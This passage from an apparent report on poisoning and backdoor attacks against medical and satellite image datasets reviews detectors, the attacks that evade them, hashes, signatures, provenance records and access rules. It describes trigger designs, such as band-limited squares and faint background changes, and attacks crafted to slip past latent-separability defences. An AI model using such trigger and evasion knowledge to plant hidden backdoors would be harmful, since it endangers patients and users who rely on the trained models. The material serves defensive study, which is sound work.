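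In the first version, the square appeared in all thirteen spectral bands. For the second version, the team used an explanation method to rank the bands by how much they helped a clean model recognise rivers. They put the square either in the six most important bands, which included red, green and blue, or in the other seven. These attacks also succeeded almost every time.

The table shows how many of the nine square sizes each defence handled successfully. The model was a small four-layer network except where noted. A dash means the paper gives no count.

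| Defence | What it does | All 13 bands | Six important bands | Other seven bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs triggers | 5 (best of four networks) | – | – |
| TABOR | Reconstructs triggers | 2 (named several classes) | – | – |
| DeepInspect | Reconstructs triggers | 2 | – | – |
| Pixel Backdoor | Reconstructs triggers | 1 | – | – |
| GangSweep | Reconstructs triggers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
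| Activation clustering | Looks for outliers | 1 | – | – |
| STRIP | Distorts images and checks whether the answer changes | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean images rarely use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, no method could defend against the band-limited attack. However, STRIP caught some cases of both versions. STRIP relies on the trigger being so strong that the model still classifies an image as "river" even after heavy distortion. Islam and colleagues consider STRIP impractical because users of a finished model rarely have the training images. A dataset curator does have them, so this objection does not apply here.

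Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger covers all the bands. When the square trigger was in only the important bands, the patch that Neural Cleanse reconstructed was about as large as the one for a clean model, so the river class did not stand out. The team also gave Neural Cleanse the attacked class and used the reconstructed patches to retrain the model. After retraining, the important-band backdoor still worked at least 72% of the time for eight of the nine sizes. When the square was in all bands, retraining cut the success rate to 18% or less for five sizes.

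These results are discouraging because the attack was simple and used a lot of poisoned data. However, a person could have caught it. The version that was hardest for the software to detect was visible in an ordinary colour picture, and displaying each band separately would have revealed a white square in either version. A fainter trigger would be harder to see, but viewing every band takes little effort.

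### What explanation maps reveal in medical images

An explanation map estimates how much each pixel in an image affected a trained model's output. If a model diagnoses a brain tumour from the empty background, something is wrong with its training data.

Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, tested three backdoors with three kinds of map. Two used brain MRI slices without tumours, relabelled "tumour". The trigger in one was a rise in the brightness of the black background from zero to one, which nobody would notice, and in the other a slight warping of the whole picture. The third used pen marks that doctors had drawn on patients' skin, already visible in 335 photographs from the ISIC archive. The team labelled all 335 "malignant", although 294 showed harmless lesions.

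| Trigger | Test accuracy | Attack success rate | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 100% | 100% | Plain saliency map exposed it; the other two did not |
| Warping | 97% | 96% | No clear separation from real features |
| Pen marks | 95% | 96% | All three pointed to the pen marks |

Nikulins and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% per class, which they took from earlier research. They tried no lower rate, so their results show that 10% is enough but don't establish the minimum.

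A saliency map is the simplest of the three kinds, since it measures how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. It revealed the background trigger even in a scan with a real tumour and no trigger, because the model still relied partly on the background. This is useful to a curator who does not know which images are poisoned. The warping trigger was harder to isolate because it altered tissue the model needed for diagnosis.

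A reviewer who knows what a sensible diagnosis depends on has to look at each explanation map, so the maps are better for checking a model on a sample of images than for sorting a million images. A misleading map can also reassure the reviewer, as two of the three did for the background trigger.

### Comparing models trained on different sources

A model trained on poisoned data should disagree with one trained on clean data about the affected images. De-Pois, a method from 2021, trains a companion model on trusted images and flags training samples on which the two models' predictions differ sharply. By default, it needs 20% of the training data to be verified. Han and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%.

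Abtahi and colleagues propose a version for hospitals called MEDLEY, which runs several models of different design, supplier and age on every case and records their disagreements. In the scenario where an insider poisons a pneumonia model, the hospital would compare the current version with the previous two and with other companies' models. Radiologists would then review the cases where the current version differed.

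Disagreement alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would therefore measure the normal rate first and look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise for one group of patients. In a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year, that rate would produce 3,000 to 5,000 disagreements. A backdoor that affected 50 scans would add less than 2% to that number, so it would stand out only if those scans had something else in common.

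Abtahi and colleagues label the proposal "unvalidated". They have not measured its false alarms, its computing requirements or the extra work for doctors, and do not know how well it would distinguish poisoning from ordinary changes in medical practice. MEDLEY also works only after a model is in use. If its models come from different companies but were all trained on copies of the same public dataset, they may have the same backdoor and give the same wrong answer. A curator merging several datasets could try the idea earlier by training one model on each source, provided the sources do not overlap.

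### Screening images that software collects automatically

The largest vision models learn from images that software selects with little human checking. For DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, the software started with trusted collections and searched about 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, keeping 142 million in all. An altered image that resembles a trusted one could get through this selection.

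Gupta and Passerone tested a way to screen images before training. An existing model, ImageBind, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses those numbers to label the image normal or poisoned. This avoids training a new model on the suspect data. They trained the classifier on 10% to 50% of a set of 500 normal and 500 altered images and tested it on the rest.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
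|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% at every training size |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.7% to 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.7% to 99.3% |
| Random forest | 98.5% to 99.4% when trained on at least 20% |

The support vector machine also did best on three larger sets, two of which contained faces instead of the everyday objects used in training. The classifiers did worse on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes and was not in the training data.

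Gupta and Passerone call the altered images poisoned, but the images were adversarial examples without triggers, and the team did not train a model on them. The results therefore do not show whether the check would find a backdoor. Half the test images were altered, far more than a curator would expect. Despite its perfect score, the check could raise many false alarms in a large dataset. With 10% of the images used for training, about 450 normal images remained for testing. Finding no false alarms among 450 images is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or 7,000 in a million.

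### Why most flagged images are innocent

As with the fake X-rays described earlier, even a good detector flags mostly clean images when poisoned ones are rare. If *p* is the poisoning rate, *T* is the share of poisoned images that the detector catches and *F* is the share of clean images it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged images that are poisoned = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

In Abtahi's scenario, 250 of a million images are poisoned. A detector that caught all 250 but also flagged 1% of the 999,750 clean images would flag 10,248 images, of which 9,998, or about 97.6%, would be clean.

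| Clean images wrongly flagged | Number of innocent images flagged | Innocent share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,988 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9,998 | 97.6% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 88.9% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 28.6% |

Only at a false alarm rate of 0.025% would half the flagged images be poisoned. SCR's best average was about ten times that rate.

A radiologist would need about 171 hours to check 10,248 flagged images at one minute each. Much of that time would be wasted if the attack was clean-label, because the radiologist might not recognise the poisoned images. Deleting all the flagged images would be faster and would remove only about 1% of the dataset.

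A second detector could narrow the list first. If it also caught every poisoned image and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, only about 100 of the 9,998 clean images would remain, and most of the final list would be poisoned. This estimate depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a clean scan that shows an unusual implant.

### Rare diseases and unusual landscapes

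Deleting all flagged images is risky because false alarms may not fall evenly across the dataset. Suppose a million scans include 1,000 of a rare disease, and 500 of those are among the 9,998 clean images wrongly flagged. The dataset would shrink by about 1%, but the disease would lose half its examples. In a land-cover dataset, the same could happen to salt pans or open-cast mines, which look unlike most other bare ground.

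Yang and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem. After they deleted the images SCR had flagged and retrained the model, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the attacked class was two to four percentage points lower than after deleting only the poisoned images.

Rare classes also make detection less reliable. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, poisoned sets of handwritten digits in which one class was larger than the other nine. Activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned images when that class was twice as large, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. Another detector, SCALE-UP, still caught every poisoned image at a ratio of 100 to 1, but its false alarm rate had risen from 17.5% to 84.3%. At 200 to 1, it too caught almost none.

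Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical dataset in which healthy scans outnumber cancer scans by more than 1,000 to 1. They also found that imbalance makes the attack easier. The same number of poisoned images succeeded more often when the target was the largest class, which would help an attacker who wants a model to label cancer scans as healthy.

Their own detector tests each image separately instead of comparing whole classes. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Poisoned images tend to change less, because the trigger keeps pushing the model towards the same answer. The curator sets the cut-off using clean images to limit false alarms. The method did better than existing defences on unbalanced data, but the team tested it on digits and everyday images, not scans.

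When a screening method needs trusted images, the curator should include some from the rare classes. Han and colleagues found that how the clean images were spread across classes mattered more than how many there were. Trusted images can be hard to obtain for a disease with only a few dozen confirmed scans.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers also have access to published detectors. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presented attacks whose poisoned images are not clearly separated from clean ones in the model's features, which defeated detectors that depend on that separation. One of these attacks was among the twelve in the SCR comparison. On CIFAR-10, FLARE detected 1% of its poisoned images, Confusion Training detected none, and SCR detected 98.6%. SCR's result is encouraging, but the attack predates SCR by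 four years and so could not have been designed to evade it.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work in every case, because without some assumption about what clean data looks like, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature that happens to go with one class. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and prove that their detector works when this is true. An attacker could break this assumption by using a weaker trigger, though the backdoor might then work less often.

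Combining detectors that make different assumptions gives an attacker more to evade, but a clean result does not prove that a dataset is safe. Curators can sometimes fix a suspicious pattern without knowing whether it is deliberate. For example, if nearly every photograph of a skin lesion with a pen mark is labelled "malignant", a model may learn to recognise the mark instead of the disease. Correcting any wrong labels or adding photographs of harmless lesions with pen marks would help whether or not someone planted the pattern.

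## Integrity checks and provenance records

Curators can screen images for signs of tampering. They can also compare the files with the publisher's originals and trace their history, which doesn't require guessing what an attack looks like. These two checks can establish whether the files are the ones the publisher released, where the images came from, and who has changed them. They don't establish whether the images and labels were correct to begin with.

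| Tool | Identity | Origin | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Yes, if the published hash is genuine | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Shows whose key signed the files | No |
| Perceptual hash | No | Can suggest a shared source | No |
| Provenance record | Only if it includes hashes | Yes, if it is accurate | Helps reviewers decide what to check |
| Screening or expert review | No | No | Partly |

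If an insider alters X-rays before the hospital publishes them, the hashes will match, the signature will be valid and the record will correctly name the hospital.

### Hashes of single files

A publisher posts the cryptographic hash of each file, and users compare it with the hash of their own copy. SHA-256, the most common algorithm, produces 256 bits, and changing a single pixel changes about half of them. No publicly known method can construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

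MD5, an older algorithm, is weaker because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. An outsider still can't forge a match for someone else's existing file, but a dishonest uploader could prepare a clean archive and a poisoned one together with matching hashes, show reviewers the first, and later distribute the second.

Community platforms provide little help with checking file integrity. For *Croissant Baker* (2026), Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues uploaded seven open datasets to Kaggle and Hugging Face and examined the machine-readable records the platforms generated. Each Kaggle record gave one MD5 hash for the whole archive, which cannot show which file has changed or check a partial download. Hugging Face's records had a placeholder where the file hashes should be.

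Computing hashes takes too little time to justify leaving them out. The team's tool, also called Croissant Baker, hashed and described 9.92 gigabytes of hospital records in 13.3 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, the 42 gigabytes of ChestX-ray14 would take about a minute, or somewhat longer because the dataset has many small files.

To detect an altered copy of a dataset, users need a hash from the original publisher. If someone uploads an altered copy of ChestX-ray14 to Kaggle, Kaggle's hash will confirm only that the download matches that copy.

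For link-list datasets, hashes can stop the expired-domain attack described earlier, because a substituted image will not match the original's hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other security agencies, recommends that curators publish a hash for every item and that users discard any item that does not match its hash. Curators should also download the images again periodically to see what has changed.

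### One scan in three versions

Suppose a public dataset includes a chest CT scan of 320 slices, each 512 by 512 pixels, and a user finds three copies of it. The first is the original file. The second has the same brightness values but is saved in a different format. In the third, an attacker has added a bright 4-by-4-pixel marker to one slice.

| Copy | Harmful | SHA-256 hash | Perceptual hash |
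|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Matches | Identical |
| Re-saved in another format | No | Does not match | Identical, if the software reads the scan's orientation the same way |
| Marker added | Yes | Does not match | At most 2 of 4,096 bits differ, which counts as a match |

SHA-256 rejects the re-saved copy and the poisoned one alike, and the two failures look the same. The perceptual hash accepts all three copies.

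The last result follows from the coarse grid that Kirchhoff and colleagues use for their perceptual hash. Each of the grid's 4,096 cells covers 32 by 32 pixels on 20 slices of this scan, or 20,480 brightness values. If a cell stores the average of these values and the marker raises 16 of them by 1,000 units (about the difference between air and water on a CT scan), the average rises by only 0.8 units.

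The cell's bit changes only if this small rise moves the cell's value above the scan's median. One other cell must then drop below the median, so at most two bits change, far below the 100-bit limit for duplicates. Even a marker running through all 320 slices would affect 16 cells and change at most 32 bits.

A perceptual hash check can also reject images with harmless changes. Kirchhoff and colleagues made small changes to 883 CT scans and counted how many still matched their originals.

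| Change | Scans that still matched |
|---|---|
| Clipping extreme brightness values | 96.2% |
| Trimming two voxels from every side | 8.7% |
| Adding two voxels to every side | 7.8% |
| Clipping and trimming | 8.5% |

However, the original was usually the closest match. Padding was the worst case, and even then a different scan was closer for only 38 of the 883. A curator could therefore use the perceptual hash to find the likely original, then line up the two scans and subtract one from the other. If the original is clean, a marker would stand out in the result.

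A publisher could hash the decoded brightness values instead of the file. This hash would still match if someone re-saved the scan without loss, but not if they added the marker. The publisher and user would have to agree on the order and number format of the values, and the method would still reject resized or lossily compressed scans.

### Hash trees for whole datasets

A dataset of 100,000 images needs 100,000 hashes, and an attacker could alter the list of hashes as well as the images. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, condenses the list into one value. For four images with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the publisher joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair again:

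*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any image changes the root. To check image 3 alone, a user hashes it, combines the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and compares the answer with the published root. For the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14, this check would need only 17 additional hashes, or 544 bytes.

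The hash tree should cover labels as well as files. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attack that changes only the labels, using about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks, averaged over three training runs, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Hashing the recordings alone would not have revealed the change, so Dahme computes each entry in the tree from a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files.

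Overall accuracy barely moved because trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so getting every truck wrong could lower it by at most 2.7 percentage points. The same arithmetic applies to a rare disease in a set of X-rays, although measuring accuracy separately for each disease would reveal the problem. The figure of 48 relabelled trucks is harder to generalize because the training set had only about 182 trucks, so the attacker had relabelled roughly a quarter of them.

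A hash tree can detect only changes made after the publisher builds it. If someone changed the labels before then, the root hash will match the false labels.

### Digital signatures

Anyone who can replace a dataset on a website can probably replace the hash beside it. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher signs the hash tree's root or a list of file hashes with a private key, and releases a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for altered files.

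Some satellite companies already supply such checks. According to Satellogic's *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables*, every delivery since 8 September 2025 has included a manifest that lists a SHA-256 hash for each file, along with a signature of the manifest. Capella Space's *Digital signature digest file* describes a similar file with SHA-256 and MD5 hashes for each order. Hashes alone do not identify who computed them, so the customer must also trust the source of the file that lists them.

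Satellogic notes that customers can use the images without checking the signature, and that the check does not detect files added to the package later. If a training program loads every image in a folder, an attacker could add poisoned images and the check would still succeed. The user can prevent this by loading only the files listed in the manifest.

A valid signature also means little unless the user knows whose key made it. The documentation for *trace-cli*, a tool for signing records of satellite data, explains how to create a self-signed certificate, which anyone can do under any name. Such a certificate can show that the same key signed two files, but not who holds the key. The agencies behind the NSA guidance therefore encourage organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which check the identity of key holders.

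Each signature covers only one version of a file, and curators routinely resize and crop images. The agencies recommend that the person who makes a change sign the new version. An append-only database, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones, would keep both versions and a description of the change. Before each training run, the developer would check the database's certificate and, if the check failed, stop and audit the data. These records would let an investigator find the step at which an altered image first appeared, provided the attack happened after the records began.

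### Signatures that have to last

Most signatures today use RSA, as Satellogic's do, or elliptic curves. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. An attacker could then work out a publisher's private key from the public one and present a poisoned dataset as an old official release. Datasets stay in use long enough for this to matter; ChestX-ray14 is already nine years old.

The agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures for training data. Dahme uses one called ML-DSA-65, from a standard NIST published in August 2024. Hash functions are less vulnerable to quantum computers. Dahme estimates that SHA-256 would keep 128 bits of security against one, so existing hash trees would not need to change.

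Publishers who have already signed datasets with RSA could record the signatures in a public append-only log. Someone might later forge a convincing signature but could not insert it into the log's past entries.

### Datasheets, Croissant and MAP

Hashes and signatures can show that a file has not changed, but not how it was collected or labelled. That information belongs in a provenance record, for which several formats exist.

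| Format | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about why and how someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and who maintains it |
| Croissant | Name, licence and creators; the location and format of each file; the fields in the data and their types; labels and training or test splits |
| GeoCroissant | Croissant's contents plus geographic details such as coordinate system, resolution and spectral bands |
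| MAP | Source datasets, how much of each the collection reuses, known overlaps, removal of duplicates, processing steps and contributors |

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which introduced datasheets, has 56 questions, according to *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024). Written answers can explain an unusual choice, such as why a team excluded certain patients. But software cannot easily compare the answers for 1,000 datasets, and a busy uploader may not write them.

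Croissant is a widely used, machine-readable format for documenting datasets. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues introduced it in *Croissant* (2024) as an extension of Schema.org, the vocabulary that many websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The format leaves the image files unchanged (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024), so a publisher can add it to an existing dataset. Al Attrach and colleagues report that hundreds of thousands of datasets now have Croissant records. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires one with every submission to its dataset tracks.

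These numbers overstate how much is known about where the data came from. Platforms generate many of the records automatically, and software can only describe what it finds in the files. In the comparison by Al Attrach and colleagues, neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face filled in the licence, citation or publication date automatically.

Croissant Baker works out file sizes, hashes and data types from the files, while the user supplies the description, creators and licence. Anyone with the files can recompute the values the tool generates, but the information the user supplies depends on the user's honesty. In tests against official standards or records written by dataset producers, the tool's output agreed on 97–100% of the data types and identifiers. This is good evidence that the tool describes files correctly, but not that a dataset came from the hospital named in its description.

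Accurate descriptions of files still help with security. For a set of 12-band Sentinel-2 images, Croissant Baker recorded the number of bands, so a reviewer would know how many to inspect for a hidden trigger. The platforms' records did not describe the images' structure. When the team deliberately removed a file and renamed a column, Croissant's checking software detected both changes. Changing a pixel would leave the structure intact, so detecting that requires comparing the file's hash with the original.

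Kirchhoff and colleagues proposed MAP, a profile with the narrower purpose of describing merged collections. For each source dataset, the maker states whether the collection reuses all or part of it and how the two are related. Other fields record each processing step, with its software and date, and whether the maker checked for duplicates by patient, scan or image.

For example, the LiTS liver scans can enter AbdomenAtlas 1.1 through two smaller datasets. If those two datasets had MAP profiles, the makers of AbdomenAtlas could see the shared source before merging them. If the LiTS maintainers later recalled ten altered scans, AbdomenAtlas users could learn that their copies might include them. They would still have to identify the scans themselves, because MAP currently records datasets, not individual images.

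Kirchhoff and colleagues designed MAP for both old and new collections, and many of its fields accept "unknown". Recording "unknown" is more honest than guessing, but a profile with many unknowns would be of little use in a recall. MAP only appeared in 2026, so few collections are likely to have a profile yet.

None of these formats prevents an attacker from entering false information. A signature can at least show who supplied the record, so others know whom to question. Honest records are enough for accidental problems, such as the duplicated liver scans.

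### What medical scans lose before release

In a hospital, each DICOM image has a unique number called the SOP Instance UID. If everyone preserved it, a curator could find exact copies of a scan across datasets without comparing pixels. Kirchhoff and colleagues call such identifiers the gold standard but found that they are often lost when datasets are published. Many datasets use other file formats, such as NIfTI or PNG, that have no place for the number. De-identification software also often removes or replaces it.

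The identifier would not prove that a scan was intact, because it is only a number in the file's header and an attacker can change the pixels without changing that number.

The DICOM standard also provides for digital signatures, which can cover an image's pixels and identifiers together. A scanner could sign each image as it produces it, and a hospital could then detect any later change. Few hospitals use these signatures. They would also be hard to keep in a public dataset, because DICOM's basic rules for de-identification remove details such as the patient's name and date of birth and replace the unique identifiers. The original signature, which covers the identifiers, then no longer matches even if the pixels are unchanged.

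A hospital could get around this by checking the scanner's signature, then removing the patient's details and signing the new file. It would keep a private table linking the hashes of the two versions. Outsiders would have to trust the hospital to do this correctly, but an investigator with access to the table could later compare a suspicious public scan with the original.

Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend preserving the original identifiers where possible and storing them separately when converting files to another format. This could conflict with privacy, since someone with access to the hospital's records could use an original identifier to look up the patient. Replacement identifiers are safer, but two research groups that de-identify the same scan separately will usually give it different ones, so curators must rely on perceptual hashes to find the overlap.

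### Tracing satellite scenes

Satellite images do not have this privacy problem, so their publishers can keep a public record of each scene from the start. The European Space Agency's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service Interface Control Document* (2024) describes such a system, which the agency designed for data from the Sentinel satellites and other sources.

The service stores a signed entry, called a trace, when an organisation creates a data product, copies it to an archive, deletes a copy or marks the product as obsolete. Each trace includes a BLAKE3 hash of the product. ESA chose BLAKE3 because it is much faster than the SHA-2 family. A trace may also include hashes of the main image files, so a user who has downloaded only one spectral band can check it.

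Traces can also list the products from which a product was made. A Sentinel image passes through several processing levels, from raw measurements to a finished picture. If ESA found an error in the raw data, these lists could help it identify every affected picture. Anyone can look up a trace or check a file without an account. Only approved organisations with a key and a certificate can add traces, so an attacker could not simply register an altered scene as official.

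This system is limited for datasets such as EuroSAT, whose tiles are new files cut from Sentinel-2 scenes and so don't have the same hash as any scene in the service. The service accepts products from outside Copernicus, so a dataset maker with permission could in principle register new tiles and link them to their source scenes. Without such links, a user must find the original scene by its coordinates and date and compare the pixels. Small differences may not indicate tampering, because ESA has since reprocessed older Sentinel-2 scenes with newer software.

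ESA states that the service does not track how people use the products. ESA therefore cannot tell how many dataset makers check their scenes, or which training sets contain a scene that ESA later marks as obsolete.

Another ESA project, SITH, aims to let each organisation that handles satellite data sign it and check the previous step. Its signatures use hash functions instead of private and public keys.

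The Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for geographic data, first published its Training Data Markup Language for AI in 2023. The standard describes datasets, individual samples and labels, and includes fields for who labelled the data and how, its quality, and the changes between versions. A record of those changes could show that someone had relabelled 200 industrial sites as farmland, if whoever made the change recorded it. Describing labels in a standard format does not protect them, so a publisher would still need to hash and sign the description. The consortium's Testbed-20 programme has also explored integrity, provenance and trust in geographic data more generally.

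### Official guidance

Six agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand wrote the NSA guidance, mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is not binding. Its advice on hashes and signatures is sound and relies on well-established technology, but some of its other recommendations suit medical and satellite images less well.

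For data collected from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would have to alter all of them. This could work for photographs of famous buildings, but a scan of a rare disease may appear on only one site. Even if other sites have copies, they may all come from the same altered file.

The agencies also suggest diluting a small number of poisoned samples with clean data. But dilution did little to stop the attacks in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, and its effect on medical and satellite images remains untested.

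Finally, the agencies recommend that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. A certificate gives the supplier a reason to check and the buyer someone to hold responsible. But an honest supplier could certify a dataset with an undetected backdoor, because the certificate covers only known problems.

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly recommends that medical device manufacturers explain how they collected their data and where it came from. The guidance also lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity risks they should consider. US law requires makers of many internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a list of their software components. A training dataset is not a software component, so a manufacturer could comply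 without naming the images used to train its model.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will set binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI. Article 10 covers training and testing data. Providers must manage how they collect data and account for its origin, as Kirchhoff and colleagues note. The data must also be as free of errors as possible for its intended purpose. Hashes and signatures can help confirm a dataset's identity and origin, but they cannot establish that it meets this last requirement.

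Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither article prescribes a particular technology, so a provider could meet its duties with signed manifests, screening, controlled suppliers or a combination of these.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already emphasises documenting the data used to test and validate clinical systems, according to Kirchhoff and colleagues.

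The duties in both articles fall mainly on the company that supplies the finished system, not on the researchers who published its training images. A company that used an unofficial copy of a chest X-ray dataset would have to reconstruct the data's history from whatever the uploader had written. If the uploader named no source, the company might have to obtain the original and retrain its model. Checking the files and saving the records before training would be cheaper.

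## Limiting access and altering images before release

Hashes and signatures help users check files they already have. Before release, publishers can also limit who may receive the images or change them so that unauthorised training fails or leaves evidence. Most access rules exist to protect patients' privacy or national security, so any protection they give against poisoning or surrogate models is a side effect.

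### Grades of access

Publishers of medical images use roughly four grades of access.

| Grade | What a user must do | What the publisher learns | Do images leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | Little more than an internet address | Yes |
| Registration | Create an account and accept terms | A name and email address, possibly false | Yes |
| Vetted access | Prove identity and purpose, then sign an agreement | Who holds a copy | Yes |
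| Secure environment | Get approval, then run the analysis where the images are stored | Who used the images and what they ran | No, only results |

Anyone can download data from the National Cancer Institute's Imaging Data Commons without an account, and more than 95% of the data is licensed for commercial reuse.

Some datasets combine open and restricted access. Anyone can see the list of files in one gated dataset on Hugging Face, but users must share contact details and prove they have completed research-ethics training to open the files. The protection depends on how carefully the uploader checks the training certificates.

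### PhysioNet

A laboratory at MIT runs PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-CXR and many other medical datasets. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, most of its data is open to anyone, but to access MIMIC and some other datasets, users must first describe themselves and their research. Staff review the application, may contact a reference, and decide whether the applicant has a legitimate interest in the data. Users must also complete a free ethics course and sign an agreement. Approval usually takes one to two weeks.

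Under the agreement, PhysioNet users promise not to try to identify patients or share access with anyone else, and to keep the data secure. Each member of a research team or class needs separate approval. Online language models may store what users send them, so PhysioNet clarified in September 2025 that researchers may use such a service only if it retains none of the data.

PhysioNet's access rules protect privacy and give it a list of users to warn if images prove faulty, which publishers of open datasets lack. But the rules would do little to stop an attacker with a university post, because an approved user who trained a surrogate model would look like any other researcher. The data use agreement also cannot prevent every leak, as the unofficial copies of MIMIC-CXR on Kaggle show.

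PhysioNet's versioning rules offer more protection against poisoning. Contributors cannot change a published dataset and must release a new version instead. PhysioNet can then block downloads of the old one. According to PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026), a download tool released in November 2026 also checks every file against the project's published checksums. Neither measure depends on vetting users, so both also work for open datasets.

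### The Cancer Imaging Archive

The Cancer Imaging Archive began restricting access to some previously open scans because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan, even if the file contains no name. Since January 2022, its *Data Usage Policy* has required users to have an account and an approved licence agreement to download brain, head and neck collections that could reveal a face.

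NIH policy later made this arrangement insufficient. The Cancer Imaging Archive's *NIH DIrective* states that the archive no longer offers the downloads that once required a login. In December 2025, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2025) listed the images in a head-and-neck cancer collection as temporarily unavailable because of the policy. The National Cancer Institute's *General Commons Detailed Update* now lists 35 of the archive's radiology collections, including several of head-and-neck cancers and brain tumours, as new additions to another repository.

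Scans of other parts of the body remain openly accessible. In May 2026, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2026) announced infrastructure changes to align with NIH policy. It also announced new collections, which included 72 openly accessible CT scans of patients with a bone marrow cancer.

A rule that restricts only scans showing faces makes sense for privacy but has little to do with attacks, since a poisoned chest scan is as dangerous as a poisoned head scan. Mirsky and colleagues trained their system for forging lung cancer on public chest scans, which such a rule would have left public.

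### NIH's draft policy

In a December 2025 draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed similar controls for all the research it supports. The policy would require controlled access for images of the face or head, genomic data, and several other types of data. One of these is personal health data, a broad category that could cover many other scans. Researchers could still share such data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and their institution judged the risk to be very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it.

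Under a draft from NIH, a repository with controlled access would have to review each request before granting it, verify the requester's identity, meet a recognised security standard and restrict sharing with certain countries. Registration alone would not be enough. NIH took comments on the draft until 18 March 2026.

The draft gives privacy and national security as its reasons. It would not require researchers to withdraw data they had already shared, though they should assess the risk. ChestX-ray14 could therefore stay open, and an attacker could keep using it.

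The draft closely follows privacy concerns, as its treatment of retina photographs shows. It counts retina scans as biometric identifiers only if they are enrolled in a system for recognising people, so that category would not cover an ordinary set of eye-disease photographs. However, retina models were among the easiest to fool in the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues.

### Restrictions by country

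The US Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts the transfer of large amounts of sensitive personal data to six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It took effect in April 2025, and full enforcement began in July. According to PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), PhysioNet complied by blocking access to certain controlled datasets for users with internet addresses or affiliations in those countries, and for other people the rule covers. NIH has barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled repositories.

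These national security rules could make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to build a surrogate model from a particular American dataset, but the service could use an open dataset or an unofficial copy instead. The rules do not affect attackers inside the United States. They also exclude many researchers with no connection to their governments' security services. PhysioNet told those affected that the block was not a judgement on their work.

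The University of Pittsburgh reports that NIH has also restricted the use of its controlled data for generative AI models. Such a restriction protects privacy, because a generator can memorise and reproduce patients' scans. It is also directly relevant to forgery, because a generator trained on real scans would be especially useful to a forger.

### Analysis where the images are stored

Researchers can sometimes study images without receiving them. *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults* (Baker, Panta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each institution keeps its brain scans on its own computers, already processed for analysis. Researchers run a standard analysis at each site and combine the results. In tests on public and private scans, the system reproduced known findings about schizophrenia, substance use and brain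 development.

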